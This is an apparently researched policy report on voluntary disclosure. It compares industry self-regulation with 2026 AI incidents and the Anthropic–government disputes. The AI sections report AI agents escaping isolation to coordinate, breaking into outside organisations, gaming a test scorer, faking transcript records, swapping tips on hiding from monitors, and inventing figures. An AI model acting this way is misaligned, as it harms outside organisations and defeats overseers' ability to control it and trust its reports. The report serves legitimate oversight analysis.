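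In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered improvements to the registry's accuracy and verifiability. In May 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) moved to rescind the rules on certification and independent verification. Better verification would have helped only if it covered the whole company, because an auditor who checked just the refitted plant would have confirmed the reduction.

### The chemical industry's promise

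In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and, with it, the public's opinion of them. The programme also aimed to avoid government intervention, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

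Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies were meant to keep reducing waste, for instance, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

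King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared Responsible Care members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which manufacturers must report their releases of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

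Adding up pounds of chemicals would have treated a poison like a mild solvent, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was one divided by the size of accidental spill that must be reported under federal law. A chemical with a limit of one pound therefore counted 5,000 times as much as one with a limit of 5,000 pounds. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of business:

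relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Standardising the scores made it possible to compare plants in different businesses. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than others like it. Improvement was measured as the fall in a company's score from one year to the next.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known companies. King and Lenox had expected dirtier companies to join, because a company with a poor record can gain most from looking like everyone else. In their main models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. They advised caution about claiming that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve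 faster.

Members' large reductions look unremarkable when compared with those of non-members, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done more to improve companies outside it, by drawing public attention to them.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, and toxic emissions are only part of what the codes covered. Later comparisons of plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution by about 16% but made accidents less likely. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a similar split in research on voluntary pollution programmes generally, which some economists consider quite effective and others useless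 or worse.

### Adding auditors

The obvious fix was to have outsiders check the members. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required outside certification of Responsible Care itself.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether third-party certification reduced emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change at members' plants with the change at others, adjusting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. On average, certification had no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation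 of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant average effect.

These are average effects, so certification may have helped at some plants. Accidents are also rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. But the results count against the idea that outside checks are enough to make a voluntary programme work. A company can pass an audit by having a procedure for reducing waste, without reducing much.

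King has since concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often also use third-party checks (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*). The certification studies are consistent with this conclusion if the checks were added to a programme that disciplined its members too little, but they didn't measure discipline directly.

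### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect plants across the country. It has no legal power to fine a company or close a plant, yet it is the best-known success of industry self-regulation.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes appalling practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement in safety standards and management afterwards, in which INPO was a powerful force. The title refers to the companies' shared risk that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which gave each a strong interest in how the others ran their plants.

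Three sources of pressure made up for INPO's lack of powers. The first was embarrassment. INPO grades plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run company has to face peers who know its grades and whose own businesses it puts at risk.

Insurance gave companies a financial reason to belong to INPO. Federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that this "created a suicide pact", and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. His blog post is an opinion piece, and he is a fierce critic of the official regulator. But the incentive he describes is plausible, because a company that refused inspection would be asking its competitors to cover a risk they couldn't assess.

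INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does have the power to close plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO kept most of its findings from the commission, which gave companies reason to be open with INPO's inspectors. But companies also knew that INPO could pass on the worst findings if they ignored its advice.

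The evidence that INPO caused the improvement is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Rees conducted well over one hundred interviews, which can show how people in the industry understood the change but can't separate INPO's effect from that of tougher regulation after the accident. There was also no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO still works closely with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the two jointly prepared the commission's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022). This shows that INPO has lasted, but the report isn't an independent assessment of either organisation because they wrote it themselves.

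### How well the threat model does

In the threat model, a company joins a voluntary programme if joining costs no more than the expected cost of a binding rule plus any reward. The programmes broadly fit this model, though none was set up to test it.

| Programme | What a company stood to lose or gain | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Fines, reduced for companies that reported | EPA inspectors | More reports from plants under scrutiny, typically of minor violations |
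| US nanomaterials programme | A possible rule for everyone, years later | EPA, against its estimate of the market | About 10% of materials covered |
| Greenhouse gas registry | A public record of reductions | The company itself | Selective reports |
| Responsible Care before certification | Expulsion, which the association had not used | The company itself | No faster cuts in emissions than at non-members |
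| INPO | Insurance, standing among peers, a possible shutdown | Other operators | Better safety, but no comparison group |

The nanomaterials programme comes closest to the model's prediction for a weak threat. Taking part required little staff time, but a rule was distant and uncertain, and it would apply to volunteers and non-volunteers alike. Most companies evidently thought their own submission would have little effect on whether the EPA wrote one.

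The model in its simplest form explains Responsible Care less well. The industry's terrible public reputation was a threat to all its companies, and companies did join. But members that did little benefited as much from the industry's improved image as members that did a lot. A threat has to reach the individual companies that shirk if it is to change what members do. Fines under the Audit Policy and a call from INPO to the regulator both do this.

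The registry shows a more serious gap in the model, which predicts whether a company will take part but is little help in predicting whether it will be frank. Companies earned the reward by reporting reductions, so that is what they reported. The EPA's fines led to disclosures that the agency could act on, but even those were typically small. Threats and rewards seem better at getting companies to report something than at getting them to disclose the worst news.

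### What stands behind disclosure in AI

AI developers face some of the pressures that helped INPO. There are only a few of them, their executives know one another, and an accident at one could bring regulation on all. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate, regulated markets and lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would find it hard to accept an inspector from a rival company. Antitrust law also limits how they could punish a member that misbehaved, as it did in the chemical industry.

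Frontier AI developers also do not share the cost of one another's accidents. No law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI, and no insurer can require both to belong to the same inspection body. If developers insured one another, poor safety at one company would cost its rivals money, giving them a reason to insist on seeing its incident records.

California and the EU can penalise developers for failing to report some events, which is something like the threat behind the Audit Policy. But neither routinely inspects developers' internal records the way the EPA inspects plants, and CAISI's model tests don't replace such inspections. Most incidents leave little trace outside the company.

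California could copy the Audit Policy's discount by offering lower fines to developers that promptly report their own violations. To discourage trivial reports, it could require developers seeking the discount to open the relevant logs to an examiner who chooses what to look at.

Companies choose their own auditors under the White House Accord, and no penalty has been announced, so the accord most resembles Responsible Care after 2005. INPO's history suggests letting the auditors take a serious finding to the government if the company's board ignores it, which would not require giving them any legal powers. The signatories have not said whether their auditors may do that.

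## What has made AI developers widen, delay or cut their disclosures

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached computer systems outside those companies. No American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The timing of the disclosures is therefore some of the best evidence of what makes a developer share bad news voluntarily.

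### How long the companies took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the affected party or a government | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were; OpenAI on 21 July | 9 days from the first break-in, none after OpenAI knew |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | About two months, including part of June | Unknown; staff say weeks before the press report | European Commission, by 7 September | Reuters, in September | Unknown |
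| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, in late September | 83 days from the breach, at least 29 after OpenAI knew |
| OpenAI and New South Wales | Around the start of October | Unknown | Within 48 hours | Unknown | At most 2 days |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic, on 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the first event to publication |
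| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | A press report, which Google confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months from event to confirmation |
| Meta | August or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The Medicare delay uses Australian dates, because it was already 19 June there when the agent got in. Anthropic's three cases happened during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

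An overseer would most want to know when each developer discovered the problem it disclosed, but that date is missing more often than any other detail. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports a breach in September found it the day before or has known since May.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found evidence that they were involved. But it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Many of them involved Artifactory, the software store from which OpenAI's agents fetched code packages. OpenAI gives these dates:

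- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and took it offline.
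- On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. It resumed its cyber tests the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

The first of these warnings came 56 days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly. Not all of that time counts as concealment, because the break-in had not yet happened when the warning came. But some staff knew that agents were communicating and getting online, while OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the message board was. The information was held up inside the company before anyone had to decide whether to tell outsiders.

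OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog within about a day of finding the damage. OpenAI followed the routine that security teams have long used to tell suppliers about flaws, but it had no such routine for telling anyone that its agents were organising among themselves.

### The Medicare email

The agent that breached Medicare's statistics portal had been researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

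OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Part of the delay was within the government. Staff at Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying people. He now thought it better to notify them "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact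 technical counterparts. His explanation fits the way OpenAI handled JFrog, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited four weeks to send even a short first notice.

The government also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to promise not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

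By October OpenAI was monitoring its training runs in real time, which Kwon said had let it alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, down from 83 days. But this improvement came after a public scandal, and one case is not enough to tell whether it will last.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, study the Hugging Face break-in. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The researchers took no payment for the assessment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

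The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. METR had already published its view of what a thorough investigation needs, which The Decoder summarised. The access it got was narrower:

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
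| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts covering most of the agents' activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had also denied its own researchers access to the research model. The transcripts included the agents' unedited written reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts. After they noted gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The reviewers could not compel anything, but being able to put the gaps in writing probably gave them some influence.

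The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' ExploitGym tasks were to break into test programs and retrieve a piece of data called a flag, but perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they did not submit those flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such transcript check, so submitting the flags would have worked.

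Agents had also faked parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the reviewers found was a small test. To get through so much material, the reviewers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the review. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The reviewers said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

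Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission supports the complaint by David Krueger, the campaigner and AI researcher, that reviewers who need a company's goodwill have to weigh how hard to push. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible.

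The review is good evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. It can't show whether OpenAI should have acted or spoken sooner, because its scope excluded the company's own investigation, the incidents in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The reviewers also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they did not see before publication. The company is still the only source for most of the dates on which it learned of events.

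### Discovery by others

Several of these disclosures came after outsiders had discovered the incidents. Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems and gone to the police five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. MyJoyOnline reports that OpenAI later added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Google confirmed its incident only after a press report.

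The clearest case is DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to it and used its pages to swap tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out. Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

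OpenAI responded with a policy for disclosing misalignment, which here means agents pursuing goals nobody intended. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the policy and the first six reports. In one, a model in training left itself notes that it had no duty to be subservient. In another, a model used exposed credentials without permission, couldn't find the figures it was looking for, and made them up.

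The reports were useful, but by 17 September, when Forlini covered them, OpenAI had known about one incident for 39 days, another for 70 and at least three for 115, based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Under the new policy, OpenAI reportedly aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. If those periods start at discovery, the oldest of these incidents would have been published in June. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it could meet every deadline and still publish long after discovery.

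OpenAI's published list of six incidents did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had told Services Australia about it a week earlier. The omission may have been justified, because Services Australia was still fixing the portal and publicity could have drawn other attackers. Even so, readers can't assume that a developer's published list is complete.

The Medicare case is also the best evidence that developers sometimes disclose problems that nobody else has found. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI was reviewing old runs because of the Hugging Face scandal, and it sent the email within days of the wiki story. The published emails don't prove that the story prompted the disclosure, but the timing suggests it was not entirely spontaneous.

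One company's scandal can also make its rivals look harder for breaches of their own. Anthropic announced its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission. It later told the Australian inquiry that, since the Hugging Face attack, it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

Searches on this scale are expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated chips. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That number depends partly on how hard a company has looked, so a developer that reports nothing may have safer agents or may not have searched.

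### Pressure from staff

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and alleged that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, but that denial does not rule out pressure from others.

It is clearer that the employees made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. The Nightingale researchers could show that the accounts had OpenAI's name on them, but only insiders could say what the company knew. Public resignations may add to the pressure. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about AI's dangers, and other former employees then spoke about their own departures. There is little reason to credit these resignations with OpenAI's policy, which the company had already promised in response to the wiki story.

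Some employees also want to publish more through official channels. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, publicly welcomed the new policy as a step towards the openness he and his colleagues wanted. If managers let them, staff like him can make voluntary disclosure work better than the developer's incentives alone would suggest.

### Legal duties, existing and expected

OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which has a legal right to reports of serious incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe.

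The contrast favours a legal duty, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it may have come after Reuters had published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly match any of the harms in the EU's code, and that reports under the code go to authorities and not to the public. OpenAI may have reported as a precaution because it was unclear whether the duty applied. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that American state laws have the same gap.

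Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents and may legislate on AI safety in 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations. He was apologising to the legislators who might write the law at the time, so his support is weak evidence that the prospect of a law had changed the company's behaviour. OpenAI had also asked Congress for mandatory rules a month earlier.

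### Useful answers

A developer may disclose because the recipient has information it lacks. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face before it was sure of a connection. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. The exchange helped OpenAI establish what had happened.

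OpenAI delayed its Medicare disclosure because it wanted more facts, although its experience three weeks before it logged that breach suggested that it could get them quickly by asking the affected party. JFrog also helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. Similarly, CAISI's findings from testing ChatGPT Agent in 2025 gave OpenAI a fix it wanted.

This motive is strongest for flaws that outsiders can help repair. It gives developers little reason to report merely that managers missed a warning, because outsiders can offer little in return.

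### A dangerous new capability

In April 2026 Anthropic gave UK AISI a preview of Claude Mythos, the model that led officials to start work on Trump's June order. A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking has good reason to involve outsiders, because they may know more than it does about attacks on critical systems and can help defenders prepare.

UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, a later and stronger version, before its release in September, although American organisations did. The Mythos record therefore suggests that a dangerous capability makes a developer want some outside help, but does not determine who provides it or ensure that stronger versions get as much outside testing as earlier ones.

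As models become more capable, developers may also have less to disclose, however willing they are, because they can see less of what the models are doing. Nolan reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and found that its written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had.

### A change of government

Government testing continued after the Trump administration took office in 2025, and more developers have joined since. But the administration later stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which reduced what the public could learn from the testing.

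Ryan promised hearings on OpenAI if the Democrats won the House, which they did in November. As a member of the minority, he can only send a letter, but from January Democrats will lead the House committees, which can issue subpoenas. If OpenAI answers his questions shortly before or after that, it will be hard to describe the answers as voluntary.

### The cost of candour

Developers often fear that admitting an incident will lead to investigations. After OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fifteen states demanded that the company preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly began an investigation before the state sued in November. Australia is examining whether the Medicare breach broke its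 laws.

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it can't have been a punishment for that disclosure. The companies' lawyers will know that the commission could still use what the companies have admitted since.

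It is hard to separate the harm a company suffers by disclosing an incident from the harm caused by the incident itself. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and had OpenAI's server name in its evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators had an 80% chance of tracing that attack without OpenAI's help, and that anyone had a 5% chance of tracing the Medicare breach. Admitting the first would then raise the chance of exposure by only 20 percentage points, while the email disclosing the second would raise it by 95. A company that weighed only its legal exposure would admit the first quickly and hesitate over the second. OpenAI did tell Hugging Face on the day it knew, and took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. The difference also has a more innocent possible explanation, because attackers' access to Hugging Face was an emergency, unlike a two-month-old breach.

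OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach added to the criticism it faced. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the Australian hearing for the company's response as well as the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Prompt reporting would not have spared OpenAI an inquiry, but it would have left less to ask about. Legislators who want early reports would do well to treat a prompt admission visibly better than a late one.

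### Competition and Anthropic's dropped pledge

Competition limits what a developer will share even when it has decided to be open. Citing commercial secrecy, OpenAI limited quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed details about the research model from the METR and Redwood report. Those details would have helped readers judge whether other developers' models might behave the same way, but would also have helped those developers copy the training. Competition for investment could instead encourage disclosure if investors come to value openness. Financial Express presented OpenAI's September disclosures as groundwork for its delayed stock market listing.

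Competition also changed what Anthropic promises to do about its own findings. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable models, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and on published Risk Reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

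The company argues that pausing alone achieves little when a rival is close behind. The rival would carry on, take the lead and perhaps be less careful, so the world would lose a cautious developer at the frontier without gaining any time. Critics see the change as part of a wider retreat from safety pledges. Their best argument is that companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is most intense, which is also when rivals are closest, so a pledge that lapses under those conditions may never apply at all.

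The new policy could improve disclosure. Under the old one, an employee who wrote that the safeguards were inadequate could have forced the company to stop work, so colleagues had a strong reason to argue for softer wording. Admitting the same problem in a Risk Report now has much milder consequences for the company. The argument for overseers without enforcement powers is the same, and so is its weakness, because a frank report may lead to no action. If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with a finding that would have required a pause under the old policy, the change will have made the company somewhat more candid, and readers will be able to see what it did next.

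## Does disclosure continue when the developer sees the overseer as hostile?

Anthropic was in open conflict with parts of the US government for much of 2026 but kept giving it access to its models. This is the best available test of whether voluntary disclosure continues despite hostility, although much of the evidence needed to settle the question is secret.

A strict test of continued disclosure is whether the developer still sends the same content through the same channel, as early as before. Continued talks are not enough, since companies and governments often keep talking after they fall out. If a developer used to hand over its models six weeks before launch with the safeguards off, and now hands them over six days before launch with the safeguards on, it has greatly reduced its disclosure, even if it has never skipped a model.

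### The contract dispute

Anthropic had supplied the US military since June 2024. By early 2026, it and the Pentagon had been negotiating for months over permitted uses of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. A court later released emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about these terms with Emil Michael of the Pentagon (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*).

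On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and Trump said the government would remove its products from all federal systems. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said the government had historically reserved that label for US adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company. It promised to sue and said no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The Pentagon denied that it was retaliating and said the dispute was over whether a supplier could restrict lawful military operations.

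The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law behind it affected only customers' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it found a replacement.

Anthropic challenged the designation in a federal district court in California and an appeals court in Washington, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A federal judge paused the designation, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend it during the case there. Both lawsuits were unresolved in May, when Tom's Hardware reported that a judge had called the designation "Orwellian".

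### Mythos and CAISI during the dispute

On 13 April, five days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was talking to the administration about Mythos. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Talking to the Trump Administration About Its Next AI Model*. He called the quarrel a "narrow contracting dispute" and promised to discuss later models too. Outlook Business reported that the company had briefed officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities before its release.

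Talks and briefings do not meet the stricter test because Anthropic chose what to say in them. Its agreement with CAISI is better evidence, because Anthropic could have let it lapse but had renegotiated it by 5 May.

By then, Collin Burns, who had given up his Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director, had lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware, relaying the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic because of the dispute. Anthropic therefore had some reason to suspect that its opponents could influence CAISI, but it kept cooperating. Because the terms of the old and new agreements are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic agreed to show CAISI as much as before.

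### Who suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent the preceding weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the launch.

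Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The restriction came from the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although his order covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

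It is doubtful whether these powers extended that far. A foreign user who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but not the model, and the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers. The Harvard essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and another company had challenged it in court by 23 June. Anthropic objected to the order but complied.

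The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter:

| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with Fable 5? | Amazon and five other testers had found a way to unlock Mythos-level hacking | The method exposed minor flaws that weaker public models could also find |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off the concerns and showed "recklessness" | It never refused to fix anything |
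| Could officials reach its leaders? | The company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| What did officials ask for? | Serious work on the flaws | Removal of the model within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |

Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, so neither version of the phone calls is well established. Anthropic's technical claim is easier to check because the company names the models it tested. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Officials have published no test results that contradict this.

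CAISI's role in the suspension remains unclear. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the bureau had acted on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work was handled elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say that CAISI had recommended the suspension. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

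### The terms for getting Fable back

Anthropic responded to the suspension by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and by offering to disclose more. On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls, it promised to give officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and show them its reports on misuse before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments continued earlier work with the government.

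Lutnick made part of this a condition in a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The letter records that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company failed "to adhere to its commitments". Publicly, he said the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

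Anthropic's disclosure to CAISI was still legally voluntary, but since June it has known that Lutnick might shut down its main product if the company stopped disclosing. Its disclosures to the department since then are therefore weaker evidence that developers will keep disclosing to a hostile overseer when they face no penalty for stopping.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had no similar quarrel with the government and signed a deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic. It previewed GPT-5.6 for officials for about a month, including in meetings between Sam Altman and the White House. Even so, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 approved companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

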